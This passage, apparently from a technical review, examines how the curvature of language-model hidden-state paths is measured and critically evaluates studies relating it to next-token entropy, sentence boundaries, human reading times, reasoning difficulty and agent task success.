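A strongly curved feature can leave a small residual if it supplies little of a neighbourhood's variance. As calculated earlier, an arc reaching half a radius either side of its centre has a residual of 0.017 on its own. If the arc supplies a thousandth of the neighbourhood's variance, and the rest is flat and lies within the fitted plane, the residual falls to 0.000017. This is the size Mabrok reports, although the arc is as curved as before.

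Other features also affect which states count as neighbours. Suppose the states lie on a circle of radius 1 and also vary in 20 other directions, each with a variance of 5. The squared distance between two states then averages 202, of which the circle contributes 2. The nearest neighbours will come from all round the circle, so a neighbourhood never covers just a short arc. A fitted plane of 22 dimensions would contain the whole circle and leave no residual.

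Curvature measurements also depend on the choice of text. Mabrok's Wikipedia passages aren't wrapped to a fixed width, so their hidden states may vary little along a curve that represents line width. A low average residual on such text doesn't show that steering in a straight line is safe for a particular feature.

### A calibration test

Running one estimator under increasingly realistic conditions would show when it stops recovering the curvature of a known curve. Sarfati and colleagues' task suits this test because the model is open and a researcher can generate lists with any mean. The researcher would use half of the lists to compute the average states, find the subspace and fit a spline, whose curvature would serve as the reference. The spline should also predict the average states for means left out of the fit, such as 325. The estimator would then be tested on individual states from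 the other half of the lists.

| Run | Points | Space | Neighbours chosen by | Likely cause of a new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averages | Known subspace | Known value | The estimator |
| 2 | Individual states | Known subspace | Known value | Scatter around the curve |
| 3 | Individual states | Full space | Known value | Other features |
| 4 | Individual states | Full space | Distance between states | Neighbours from distant parts of the curve |

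Run 4 matches how researchers usually measure a whole layer. It needs a control in which the researcher moves each state from the curve to the matching point on a straight line, keeping the spacing and everything else unchanged. If the estimator gives the same result for the bent and straightened states, it isn't detecting the bend.

The researcher could then enlarge the curve's contribution to the states until the two results differ. This gives the smallest share of variance at which the estimator can detect a bend of that shape, which is worth reporting with any claim that a layer is flat. Enlarging a curve proportionally lowers its curvature, so the reference value must be recalculated for each size.

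Anyone who can reproduce the line-break curve in an open model can use it as a further check. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curve bends more sharply with each of the first few layers, so an estimator should report higher curvature at each successive one.

Testing whether an estimator detects intrinsic curvature requires a surface, because every curve, including those above, has zero intrinsic curvature. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama long sequences of these words, generated by random walks between neighbouring points. The average hidden states for the 25 words formed a sheet shaped roughly like part of a sphere, which should have positive intrinsic curvature. But with only 25 averages, the reference curvature would depend heavily on which surface was fitted to them.

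As of October 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of this kind for a language model, though one may exist under another name. The estimator tests described earlier use artificial shapes, while the studies of days, counts and beliefs fit their curves using known values. More test curves may soon be available, because Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) includes a method for finding curved features without knowing in advance what they represent.

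## Testing curvature against the model's uncertainty

According to the straightening hypothesis, training a model to predict the next token makes its token paths straighter, because a straight path is easier to extrapolate. If so, a trained model should have straighter paths than an untrained one, and it should be less certain of the next token where its path bends more. Bending the path artificially should also make the model less certain. Researchers have found some support for each prediction, but the effects are small, and most can be explained without extrapolation.

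### The first test in language models

Hosseini and Fedorenko ran GPT-2 XL on 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words and averaged the turning angles in each sentence at each layer. In the input layer the average was about 120 degrees, the same as for 8,408 paths they generated through unrelated random points. The average fell to roughly 110 degrees in the middle layers, and curvature dropped by up to about 20 degrees for individual sentences. In the later layers, curvature stayed low for some sentences and rose for others. In a copy of GPT-2 XL with untrained weights, curvature showed no systematic change across the layers.

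Paths straightened more in larger models across five members of the GPT-2 family, which ranged from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. The models also differ in depth and width, so this comparison can't identify which property matters. Hosseini and Fedorenko then trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on data sets of different sizes. There was almost no straightening with a million tokens. It increased with data set size up to 100 million tokens and was about the same at a billion.

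They also gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven. From about layer 7 on, its continuations had straighter paths than the human-written ones. This fits the hypothesis, but generated text may also contain more common words, whose shorter embeddings can make a path look straighter.

The last experiment compared curvature with surprisal, which Hosseini and Fedorenko computed from counts of three-word sequences in a large collection of web text. If a word follows the previous two words a quarter of the time, its surprisal is 2 bits. Surprisal computed this way measures how predictable the text is, not how uncertain GPT-2 XL was. Sentences with higher average surprisal tended to have more sharply bent paths. The correlation peaked around layer 20, at no more than about 0.2. The untrained model showed no such correlation beyond its first layer.

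The same general pattern appeared in Pythia-1.4B, OPT-1.3B and RWKV, a recurrent network without standard attention. It also appeared in the later layers of BERT-large, which learned to fill in masked words from the text on both sides, so straightening doesn't require training on next-token prediction.

### Straighter paths without extrapolation

Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge another explanation for their results. Some information that helps with prediction, such as the topic, changes slowly over a text. A model that keeps this information in its hidden states will have similar successive states, and this alone makes the path straighter.

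A modest resemblance between consecutive states is enough to explain the size of the effect. If each state has a cosine of 0.32 with the previous one, measured from their common mean, and is otherwise random, the path turns by 110 degrees. The best forecast of the next state is then the current state shrunk toward the mean, and knowing the last step doesn't improve the forecast. The next state is easier to predict than an unrelated one only because it resembles the current state.

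The measured straightening even makes the last step a worse predictor of the next one. Suppose all steps have the same length and a forecast adds a fixed multiple of the last step to the current state. The best multiple is cos θ, where θ is the turn, and it leaves an error of sin θ step lengths. At 120 degrees the best multiple is −0.5, because a path through unrelated states tends to double back, and the error is 0.87. At 110 degrees the best multiple is −0.34 and the error rises to 0.94. With further straightening, the error would not drop below its value at 120 degrees until the turn was less than 60 degrees.

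A forecast that uses many earlier states might still improve as the path straightens. Researchers could test this by fitting one forecast that uses only the current state and another that also uses earlier states, then comparing them on new text. If extrapolation works, the second should do better and give the last step a positive weight.

Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest training models on artificial data sets that differ in how much earlier context matters. If paths straightened even where only the most recent tokens helped with prediction, slowly changing context couldn't be the reason. They also disabled parts of GPT-2 XL and found that removing attention from an early layer reduced straightening most. That result fits both explanations, because attention could make neighbouring states similar or supply the earlier information needed for extrapolation.

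### Curvature and next-token entropy

King and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as next-token entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p over all next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, while two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits.

King and colleagues used GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, which differ in training text and in how they encode token position. One set of texts came from LAMBADA, a collection of story passages whose final word people can guess only after reading the whole passage. The other contained 5,815 sentences of 10 to 30 tokens. For each token, they used the average of the last three completed turns to predict the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. They fitted a straight line to nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every tenth.

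Higher curvature correlated with higher entropy in the middle layers. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, near the layers where curvature was lowest (around layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL).

A correlation of 0.15 means that curvature accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in entropy (0.15² = 0.0225). Predicting entropy from curvature would reduce the typical error by only about 1 per cent compared with always guessing the average. Curvature is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty for individual tokens. It is also rarely needed for that purpose, because anyone who can read the hidden states can usually compute the entropy exactly. The correlation is useful mainly as a clue to how the model makes predictions.

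The correlation between curvature and entropy strengthens early in training. King and colleagues examined Pythia-2.8B after 0, 0.007, 0.07, 0.7, 7 and 70 per cent of a training run of 300 billion tokens. At the first three checkpoints, curvature was high in every layer and predicted entropy only weakly. By 0.7 per cent, curvature had fallen in the early and middle layers and its correlation with entropy had risen sharply. These changes could have happened at any point between about 210 million and 2.1 billion tokens. A model learns a great deal over that period, so we can't conclude from their timing that one change caused the other.

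### What the controls rule out

The untrained checkpoint rules out the architecture alone as the source of the link. The other controls are less decisive.

King and colleagues tested two other predictors of entropy, the average length of the last three hidden-state vectors and the average length of the last three steps. In the straightest layers, both predicted entropy less well than curvature did. But they tested each measure in a separate regression, so the comparison doesn't show whether curvature still predicts entropy among tokens with similar vector lengths. This matters because vector lengths also affect the size of a turn.

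They did test whether adding curvature improved a regression on token frequency alone. To estimate frequencies, they had each model generate 1,000 sequences of 30 tokens and averaged its next-token probabilities over every position. They plot the improvement for each layer but do not state its size. The regression used the probability itself rather than its logarithm, so tokens with frequencies of one in ten thousand and one in a million had almost identical values, and the regression may not fully control for frequency.

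None of these controls accounts for a token's position in the sentence. Suppose a tenth of the tokens come soon after the start of a sentence, and their average curvature and entropy are both 1.3 standard deviations above those of other tokens. This would produce a correlation of 0.15 even if curvature and entropy were unrelated within each group. Researchers could test for this by comparing tokens at similar distances from the start of a sentence, or by analysing punctuation, function words and content words separately.

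### Pushing the hidden states

To test for a causal effect, King and colleagues altered the hidden states while keeping the text fixed. They used LAMBADA passages and intervened at layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of Pythia-2.8B. For each token, they perturbed the hidden state 300 times, each time by a fifth of the distance to the next token's state, and ran the remaining layers. They then calculated the correlation between the resulting changes in curvature and entropy for each token, and averaged it over tokens.

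The experiment used five families of pushes, which differed only in the directions allowed.

| Family | Directions allowed | Curvature and entropy change together? |
|---|---|---|
| Full space | Any | Not reliably |
| Random subspace | A randomly chosen plane | Not reliably |
| Activation subspace | The two directions in which the layer's states vary most | Not reliably |
| Trajectory subspace | The two main directions of the passage's own steps | Yes |
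| Planar subspace | The plane containing the last two steps | Yes, most strongly |

King and colleagues show the average correlations in a bar chart but don't give their values. They conclude that entropy depends on curvature along the path and that the model's predictions are robust to curvature changes in other directions.

The positive average correlation means that sharper turns tended to come with higher entropy. The planar pushes may follow directions to which the output is sensitive, but sensitivity alone can't explain this correlation. It would make the changes in entropy larger, but entropy would be as likely to fall as to rise when curvature rose, so the average correlation would be near zero.

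The contrast between the families is weaker evidence, because geometry alone would produce much of it. Let c be the direction in which a push increases curvature fastest, and g the direction in which it increases entropy fastest. For small pushes spread evenly over a space, the correlation between the changes in curvature and entropy equals the cosine between the parts of c and g that lie in that space. c always lies in the plane of the last two steps, where the path turns. Restricting pushes to this plane therefore keeps all of c but may discard most of g, which makes the cosine larger.

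If g had no special relation to the plane, the correlation would be about 28 times larger in the plane than in GPT-2 XL's full space (√(1,600/2) ≈ 28). A correlation of 0.28 for planar pushes would then shrink to about 0.01 for unrestricted ones, which would look like zero on the same graph. The random plane doesn't control for this because it contains almost none of c. The same model could therefore produce both results without being robust to changes of curvature in other directions.

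King and colleagues partly address the problem by reweighting the pushes so that every family changes curvature by similar amounts. But the ranges of these changes barely overlap between families. For steps of equal length, a planar push can change the last turn by up to 11.5 degrees, while a push in a random direction typically changes it by well under one degree. Only about one planar push in 18 would change it that little. King and colleagues also limit each push's weight to between 0.1 and 10, so the larger bends would still influence the planar result.

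A push that sharpens the turn also changes the information in the state. For a turn of 110 degrees and equal steps, pushing along c mostly subtracts the previous token's state and adds the state of the token before it. Replacing recent information with older information could make the next token harder to predict, regardless of the path's shape. A control could add the state from, say, five tokens earlier, after removing the part that lies in the plane of the last two steps. This would insert old information but leave the turn almost unchanged. If entropy rose just as much, curvature would probably not be the cause.

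The effect also depends on the layer. Pushes in the early layers had little effect, and in the late layers of Pythia-2.8B, planar pushes that increased curvature tended to lower entropy. King and colleagues discount this reversal because the late pushes also substantially reordered the candidate tokens, whereas pushes in the middle layers mostly preserved their order. The distinction is reasonable, but it limits the causal claim to the middle layers.

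### Training with a curvature penalty

King and colleagues also trained small models to have straighter or more sharply bent paths. Each was a 12-layer GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens from books and Wikipedia. One version had a penalty on the average turn in layers 7 and 8, another had a reward for turning, and a third had neither. They trained each version three times, starting from different random weights.

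The penalty straightened the paths in the middle layers and the reward bent them, while the loss on new text stayed similar. The model with the penalty had slightly lower entropy than the ordinary model on all three test sets, and the model with the reward had higher entropy on two of them. King and colleagues measured these differences only on sentences whose curvature had moved in the intended direction under both the penalty and the reward, so the results may not hold for all text.

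This is better causal evidence than the pushes, because the models could adapt to the change during training. It still doesn't show that straighter paths improve prediction. Suppose one token is correct 70 per cent of the time and a second token is correct otherwise. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy and an average loss of 0.881 bits each. An overconfident model that assigns 0.75 and 0.25 has an entropy 0.070 bits lower, but its loss is only 0.009 bits higher. Lower entropy with a similar loss could therefore be mild overconfidence, and King and colleagues leave open the effect on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

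### Longer contexts in Gemma 2

The studies so far compare different tokens or different models. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* tests whether paths in the base version of Gemma-2-27B become straighter as the model picks up a pattern from its prompt, without further training.

In one task, the researchers placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and generated sequences by stepping at random between neighbouring words. They gave the model only these sequences, which were up to 1,024 words long, and not the grid. They then measured its path over new five-word walks inserted early or late in the sequence. In the late walks, the model gave much higher scores to words that were neighbours on the grid, and its paths were straighter.

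A harder version replaced each grid point with four related words, such as four animals, and chose one at random on each visit. Paths again became straighter with more context. This happened even for pairs of words that had never appeared next to each other, which suggests the model had learned the hidden grid and not just a list of pairs.

The results differed for prompts made of separate questions and answers. In the table, d is the difference in average straightness between the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation.

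| Task | Part of the text | Effect of more context on the path | Size, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word grid | New walk | Straighter | 0.75 |
| Hidden grid | New walk | Straighter | 1.16 |
| Hidden grid | Word pairs not seen before | Straighter | 0.6 |
| Countries and capitals | Question | Less straight after the first example | 2.18 |
| Countries and capitals | Fixed text before the answer | Straighter | Not given |
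| Countries and capitals | Answer | No significant change | Not given |
| Riddles | Question | No significant change | 0.18 |
| Riddles | List of choices | Straighter | 1.8 |
| Riddles | Answer | Less straight | 1.0 |

For countries and capitals, the researchers analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly, which shows that it could solve the task without straightening the path at the answer. They conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. However, curvature is difficult to measure at the answers, because a name such as "Riga" is probably only a token or two long and any turn measured there also depends on the surrounding text.

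The grid results fit the hypothesis less well than they seem to. In a random walk, the last step gives almost no information about the direction of the next, so there is little to extrapolate. Learning the grid could still straighten the path simply by moving neighbouring words close together. If the model arranged its states as a flat copy of the 6 × 6 grid, an unrestricted random walk would turn by 97 degrees on average, compared with 120 degrees for unrelated states.

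Average straightness also correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to neighbouring words. That figure comes from only five context lengths, and two quantities that both rise steadily with context will correlate strongly even if they are unconnected. The researchers did not alter the states to test for a causal link.

### Training for straight paths

In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) add a straightness term to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. Their Geodesic Hypothesis is that an error-free sequence of tokens follows a geodesic, the shortest route between nearby points on a surface. They infer that the path should be locally straight and treat sideways departures from it as noise. However, local straightness doesn't require the path to be a geodesic, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short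 enough distance.

The method picks three tokens at random positions s < r < t and takes their last-layer states. It then adds

1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s)

to the usual loss, with a weight that worked best between 0.01 and 0.08 in most tests. The term is 0 if the three states lie in order on a straight line. Because the tokens can be far apart, it straightens the overall route more directly than the turns between successive tokens.

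After ordinary fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the term was about 1.4, close to the 1.5 that a path through unrelated states would give. Huang and colleagues compare the result to Brownian motion, but that is a kind of random walk, which would give 1.0. Training with a weight of 0.08 lowered the term to 0.6, which corresponds to a turn of about 66 degrees.

The main gain was on a synthetic data set for translating English descriptions into regular expressions. Fine-tuning with the straightness term on a sixteenth of the training examples matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on all of them. Huang and colleagues repeated the smaller sets proportionally more often, so the method needed fewer examples but no less computing time. They also report higher accuracy across several other data sets and model families. Their claim that the result violates the scaling laws for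 training data goes too far, because those laws mainly describe pretraining on broad text and this was fine-tuning on one narrow task.

One comparison in the Semantic Tube Prediction paper bears directly on the straightening hypothesis. The researchers replaced their loss term with a penalty on the average angle between successive steps, much like the one King and colleagues used. This penalty gave the lowest accuracy of the four types of added loss they compared. The benefit of Semantic Tube Prediction therefore doesn't seem to come simply from reducing token-path curvature.

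### A direct test of extrapolation

Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, tried the same method on mathematical reasoning. The study is a single-author preprint from a university course, but unlike the larger studies, it directly measures how well a straight line forecasts the next state. Yuan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 6,132 worked solutions, with a special marker between steps. To forecast the state at the next marker, Yuan took the state at the current marker and added the change since the previous one.

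The table gives the squared error of this forecast as a share of the squared length of the true state. The column for predicting no change is an estimate that assumes successive changes have equal lengths. The accuracy figures are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version of the model | Average turn between markers | Error, repeating the last change | Error, predicting no change | GSM8K accuracy |
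|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 106° | 0.955 | 0.38 | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 107° | 0.600 | 0.23 | 73.0% |
| Straightness term at random tokens | 72° | 0.226 | 0.16 | 66.9% |
| Straightness term at successive markers | 10° | 0.006 | 0.2 | 73.0% |

In the original model, extrapolation did far worse than assuming the state would not change. Yuan also trained a small neural network to forecast from the last two states. Its error was 0.385, about the same as the estimated error of predicting no change. These results give no evidence that the model's states were arranged for extrapolation, though the paths run between steps of reasoning, not between successive tokens.

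Straightness and accuracy were also largely independent. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by about four percentage points without straightening the path. Adding the term at the markers then made the path almost straight, but accuracy stayed exactly the same.

The random-token version, which follows the method of Huang and colleagues, was six points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, a gap of more than three standard errors with 1,319 test problems. But Yuan may have made the straightness term too strong. The paper states a weight of 1 for the version with markers. If the random-token version used the same weight, that was 200 times the value that worked best for Huang and colleagues on GSM8K. Yuan also reports a single accuracy for each version, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between training runs.

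The largest model in these studies is Gemma-2-27B, from 2024, and none of them tests a frontier model. King and colleagues note that the link between curvature and entropy hasn't been tested in larger models. Researchers outside the main AI companies can't obtain the hidden states of closed models, but they could repeat the correlation measurements and the push experiments on large open-weight models. The curvature penalty is harder to test at that scale because each condition requires training a new model.

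## Testing curvature against sentence structure, reading times and reasoning

Curvature accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in next-token entropy, but it could still track things that entropy does not, such as the end of a sentence, the effort a reader puts into a word, or the course of a long solution. Researchers have compared it with all three. Each comparison is informative only if curvature adds information beyond a simpler measure, such as the punctuation in the text, the surprisal of the word or the length of the solution.

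### Sentence endings

He and colleagues found that paths straighten and local intrinsic dimension peaks at the last word of a sentence. They used the Natural Stories corpus, ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and averaged the states of each word's tokens to get one vector per word. Token-path curvature at the last layer also rose just before the final word and fell back after it. Surprisal and the size of the change between successive states peaked at the first word of the next sentence.

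The researchers then tested whether gradual changes in the text could explain these patterns. They predicted each measure from three quantities: the number of grammatical links still open at a word, the distance spanned by the links that close there, and how much the word's meaning differs from that of the previous four words. They then added a yes-or-no term for whether the word ends a sentence. They compared the regressions using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines closeness of fit with a two-point penalty for each added term. The extra term improved the fit considerably for local dimension and for both kinds of path, but only slightly for surprisal.

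Sentence-final words are therefore unusual in ways that the three quantities don't capture. This doesn't show that curvature helps find sentence boundaries, since curvature was the outcome in these regressions and full stops already mark nearly every boundary in the text.

### What the full stop contributes

The full stop may also cause the pattern. He and colleagues count each punctuation mark as part of the word before it, so their vector for "closed." averages the state at "closed" with the state at the full stop. Their regressions control for word position and story but not for punctuation, so they can hardly separate the effect of ending a sentence from the effect of being averaged with a full stop.

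Averaging alone can straighten a path. If all the states are unrelated and have length 1, measured from their common mean, the average of two of them has length 0.71. By the formula given earlier for states of unequal length, the path then turns by about 109 degrees at the averaged word, compared with the usual 120, and by about 125 degrees at the words on either side, which now have a short neighbour. Curvature would rise before the boundary, drop at the final word and rise again, which resembles the reported pattern. However, if the full stop's state were more than about 1.7 times as long as the final word's, the path would turn more than usual at the final word.

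The peak in dimension may have a similar explanation. A circle is one-dimensional, but the midpoints of pairs of its points fill the disc, which is two-dimensional. Averaging a word's state with a full stop's state that varies with context could likewise add directions of variation.

A direct check would use the state at the last token before the punctuation. Qwen3-4B processes text from left to right, so the full stop that follows can't affect that state. If the local dimension still peaked there, the model would have to be predicting the end of the sentence. Words followed by commas would also be a useful comparison, because they involve the same averaging without a sentence boundary.

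### Human reading times

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* tests whether people read more slowly when a word takes a model's path in an unexpected direction. For each word, the study fits a straight line to the states of the previous three words, extends it by one step and measures the distance to the actual state. If the earlier states are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the forecast is

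(4h₃ + h₂ − 2h₁)/3.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, this correctly gives 4. The extrapolation error is the distance between the forecast and the actual state. It depends on step length as well as on the turn, so it is related to curvature but not identical to it.

The reading times come from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word. The baseline regression includes the word's length, position and frequency, and the previous word's reading time. The study adds surprisal to this baseline, then extrapolation error. The table shows how much adding extrapolation error improves AIC beyond surprisal, using states from a middle layer.

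| Reading material | Model | Improvement in AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Garden-path sentences | GPT-2 Small | 10.7 |
| Garden-path sentences | GPT-2 Medium | 1.6 |
| Garden-path sentences | GPT-2 Large | 13.1 |
| Natural Stories | GPT-2 Small | 2.5 |
| Natural Stories | Pythia-160M | 67.0 |
| Natural Stories | Pythia-410M | 13.3 |

Garden-path sentences lead the reader into a wrong interpretation, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell". The data contain 95,173 readings by more than 2,000 people, but only 24 sentences, each in two versions, with three words analysed in each version. There are therefore at most 144 different values of extrapolation error, and a few unusual sentences could produce the gain. According to the study, the gain shrinks when the regression includes a separate average reading time for each sentence.

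The gain also changes erratically with the settings. In the middle layer of GPT-2 Small, it is 10.7 with a window of three words, zero with five and 31.4 with seven. In the last layer, it is 56.4 with five words. The study reports that three words at the middle layer consistently did best, but its own results contradict this.

Natural Stories has many more words, and the effect there is small. Words with low surprisal and high extrapolation error took about 0.8 per cent longer to read than words low on both, or 2.4 milliseconds for a word normally read in 300. Words with high surprisal and low extrapolation error took about 4 per cent longer, or 12 milliseconds. The correlation between the two predictors was only 0.044, so extrapolation error isn't just another measure of surprisal.

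The result could still reflect the previous word. In the forecast error, the previous word's state has a weight of 4/3, which is larger than the current word's. If the states were unrelated and equally long, the previous word would supply 53 per cent of the expected squared error and the current word 30 per cent. Readers often slow down on the word after a difficult one, and the baseline includes the previous word's reading time but not its length, frequency or surprisal. Word class could also explain the result, since the words with low surprisal and high error included many connectives, such as "and", "as" and "that".

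The study tries to rule out the simpler explanation that the measure only reflects how far the state moves. In GPT-2, larger steps went with faster reading, while larger extrapolation errors went with slower reading. But in Pythia, both measures were related to reading time in the same direction, so the contrast isn't general. Step size and extrapolation error had a correlation of only 0.16 in GPT-2, which is oddly low because both depend heavily on the gap between the current and previous states. For unrelated states, the correlation would be above 0.7. A few extreme states, perhaps at the start of each chunk of text, could distort the correlation.

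### Momentum or unrelated states

The proposed explanation for the reading-time effect is that text has local momentum, which readers follow. As evidence, the study reports the absolute cosine between the fitted line and the next step. This was 0.44 in GPT-2's middle layer, compared with 0.029 for random directions.

This comparison again uses the wrong null. The line and the next step share the state h₃, with opposite signs, so unrelated states give a cosine of −0.5. Taking the absolute value makes that reversal look like persistence. With a five-word window, unrelated states would give 0.45, and the measured value was 0.39. One step further, where the two directions share no state, the measured value fell to 0.10, close to the random value. The middle layer therefore behaves much as it would without momentum.

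At the last layer, the value was 0.61, then 0.54 at each of the next three steps. This plateau suggests that the states vary mainly along a few shared directions. If all the states lay on one line, every pair of steps would have an absolute cosine of 1, even if the path moved back and forth erratically.

Another difficulty is that in the boundary study, which used the same stories, readers slowed down at sentence-final words, where Qwen3-4B's path was straightest. If straighter paths meant easier reading, they should have sped up. The two studies used different models and layers, and punctuation may have caused the straightening, but their results can't simply be combined as support for one theory.

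Extrapolation error may still predict reading times a little better than surprisal alone. The evidence that it does so because readers extrapolate is weak.

### Straightening in the brain

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*, looked for straightening in brain activity. They used functional MRI recordings of two people who each heard the same ten-minute story ten times, and compared four brain regions, from the auditory cortex to the prefrontal cortex. The recordings were too noisy to measure angles directly, so they averaged the activity in each region into a single signal and estimated how strongly each value resembled the one before, on a scale where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means that changes persist indefinitely.

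The researchers drew the link to curvature from a simulation of artificial paths, in which each state was a fraction of the previous one plus random noise. A larger fraction gave a straighter path. In the recordings, the fraction tended to be larger in regions associated with later stages of language processing, and the auditory cortex differed significantly from the other three regions in both listeners. The order of the regions stayed the same when the researchers compared parts of each region with similar noise levels.

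The simulated paths are a poor model of prediction by extrapolation. As calculated earlier, such a path turns by at least 90 degrees on average, and its last step doesn't help forecast the next state. The results therefore support the finding from earlier work on timescales that some brain regions change more slowly than others. They don't show that brain activity follows a path whose direction helps predict what comes next, and a single averaged signal per region has no direction to measure.

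### Logical form and topic

Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the logic of written arguments from their subject matter. They wrote out each pattern of deduction on several topics and in several languages, so that two texts could share only their logical form, or share a topic but differ in logical form. They recorded a model's representation after each step of an argument, then compared arguments by the representations themselves (positions), the changes between consecutive steps (velocities), and Menger curvature.

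Positions clustered mainly by topic. Arguments with the same logical form had more similar velocities and curvatures, even when their topics and languages differed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models trained only to predict the next token can learn logical structure that doesn't depend on content.

Subtraction explains part of this, because a vector shared by all the states cancels when one state is subtracted from the next. If the topic adds such a vector, it would dominate the positions and be absent from the velocities, regardless of how well the model represented logic.

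Logic is only one possible explanation for the remaining similarity. Two versions of the same deduction also have conditionals and conclusions in the same places, and words such as "if" and "therefore" have equivalents in every language. The researchers' shuffling test destroyed the similarity, but it disrupted the order of sentence types as well as the logic. A stricter control would keep the sentence types and connecting words in place but change which conclusion follows. The experiment also compares kinds of argument, so it doesn't test whether curvature differs between good and bad reasoning.

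### Length as a confound

Comparing successful and failed reasoning is harder because the runs differ in length. *Geometry of Divergence* found that failed runs of AI agents were systematically longer because of retries and stalled exchanges, and warns that a longer path accumulates more bending and variance whether or not the run succeeds. A detector based on total bending could therefore be measuring only the length of the run.

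Dividing by length or averaging over a run doesn't necessarily remove the effect of run length. Suppose that in every run, successful or not, the cosine between successive steps is −0.1 for the first four measurements and −0.3 afterwards. A run with four measurements averages −0.1 and a run with eight averages −0.2. If failed runs are longer, they will look more curved on average, even though both groups have the same cosine at each position.

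Gjølbye and colleagues used regression to correct for length. Besides the programming problems described earlier, they used 500 mathematics problems and 500 satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. They paired each of their six reasoning models with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The table gives the median correlation between difficulty and directness after correcting for length.

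| Problems | Reasoning models | Paired chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two kinds of model differ clearly only on the programming problems. The difference holds among correct answers, where the reasoning models' median is +0.40, but is much smaller among incorrect ones (+0.10).

The finding for the measure closest to local curvature is less secure. Gjølbye and colleagues calculated how much Menger curvature varied along each path. In the reasoning models, curvature varied less on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of about −0.5 after the main correction for length. The median ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four methods of correction, although they describe this measure as the more stable of the two. The value near zero apparently came from comparing problems in bins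 of similar length. The main correction also left a moderate negative correlation between variability and length. Since harder problems have longer solutions, that remaining correlation would itself produce a negative correlation with difficulty.

### Path shape against a probe

Gjølbye and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict difficulty from the state at the last token of the prompt. On programming problems, the probes worked about as well for the chat models as for the reasoning models, so the difference in path shape can't be explained just by how well a probe can predict difficulty. The comparison doesn't show whether path shape predicts anything about a particular run, such as whether it will succeed, that a probe would miss.

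They then removed the probe's direction from the recorded states of one reasoning model and recalculated the paths. The correlation between difficulty and corrected directness barely changed. This result was likely regardless of what the direction represents, because the states have 3,584 coordinates and removing one direction usually has almost no effect on path lengths. Removing random directions had equally little effect.

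A more direct experiment added the difficulty direction to the states while the model was working, at nine strengths, and compared it with a random direction and one perpendicular to the difficulty direction. None of the three had a consistent effect, but the experiment could have detected only a large one. At a strength of zero, nothing is added, so the three conditions should agree, yet their correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction doesn't cause the differences in path shape, and they leave the cause open.

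### Deciding when an agent should think

*Geometry of Divergence* comes closest to a practical use. It tracked Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B through multi-turn conversations, recording one hidden state per turn, at the end of the user's message. The tasks were mathematics and coding problems revealed in pieces, and simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

Besides the cosine between successive steps, the study measures variance slope. At each turn it calculates the total variance of the states so far, then fits a straight line to these values. A positive slope means the states spread out as the conversation goes on, which the study calls expansion, and a negative slope means contraction.

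In all six reported combinations of task and model, the average cosine was 0.03 to 0.15 lower in failed runs than in successful ones. For turns near 90 degrees, that is about 2 to 9 degrees more turning. Failed runs also had lower variance slopes, but the difference was not significant for either model on the airline task. The study interprets this as premature convergence.

It indexes the measurements by turn number to account for length, which is a sound basis for comparing runs at a given turn, such as turn five. But the main comparisons use values for whole runs, and variance slope depends on how long a run lasts. Suppose the variance in every run rises from 1 to 2 to 3 and then stays at 3. The fitted slope is 1 after three values and about 0.15 after ten. Longer runs would therefore have lower slopes even if behaviour did not differ, and the reported result is in the same direction.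 Comparing runs at a fixed turn is also a problem late in the conversation, because the runs that succeeded quickly have already ended.

Failed and successful runs also differ in the types of action the agent takes. On the airline task, three consecutive replies to the customer without using tools made up 23.6 per cent of three-action sequences in failed runs and 9.1 per cent in successful ones. This difference can be measured from a log of the agent's actions, without hidden states.

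The study then used its measures to decide when the Qwen models should write out their reasoning before acting. One rule triggered reasoning when the path turned back sharply, and another when the variance slope was high. Both rules also triggered reasoning on the first two turns, before the measures were available. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| When the model reasons | Shop, 14B | Airline, 14B | Shop, 32B | Airline, 32B | Average |
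|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.6 | 19.6 | 34.7 | 13.6 | 24.1 |
| First two turns only | 36.1 | 34.8 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 34.9 |
| Always | 30.7 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 35.3 |
| High variance slope | 39.3 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 | 38.1 |
| Sharp turn | 39.7 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
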